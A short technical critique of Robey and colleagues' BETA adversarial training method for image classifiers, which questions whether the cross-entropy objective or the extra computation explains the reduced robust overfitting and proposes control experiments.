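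Robey and colleagues conclude that their formulation eliminates robust overfitting, which they attribute to using cross-entropy as the attacker's objective. The results support the first claim fairly well for this architecture and data set, although the network trained with five-step BETA still lost 1.4 points in one test. The explanation is less certain. If attacking with cross-entropy made training ineffective, the best versions of the networks trained with the other methods should also do much worse than BETA's, but the gaps between them are small.

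BETA training also uses far more computation, as Robey and colleagues acknowledge. With ten classes and 10 steps, it computes 90 attack gradients for each training picture, compared with 10 for PGD. The stronger attack alone might slow overfitting, whatever its objective. Two more training runs would help to separate these explanations, one attacking cross-entropy with 90 gradients per picture and the other attacking the margin loss with only 10. If only the second avoided the late fall in robust accuracy, the objective would be the likelier cause. The published comparison includes neither run. Stopping the other methods early recovers most of the difference without extra computation.
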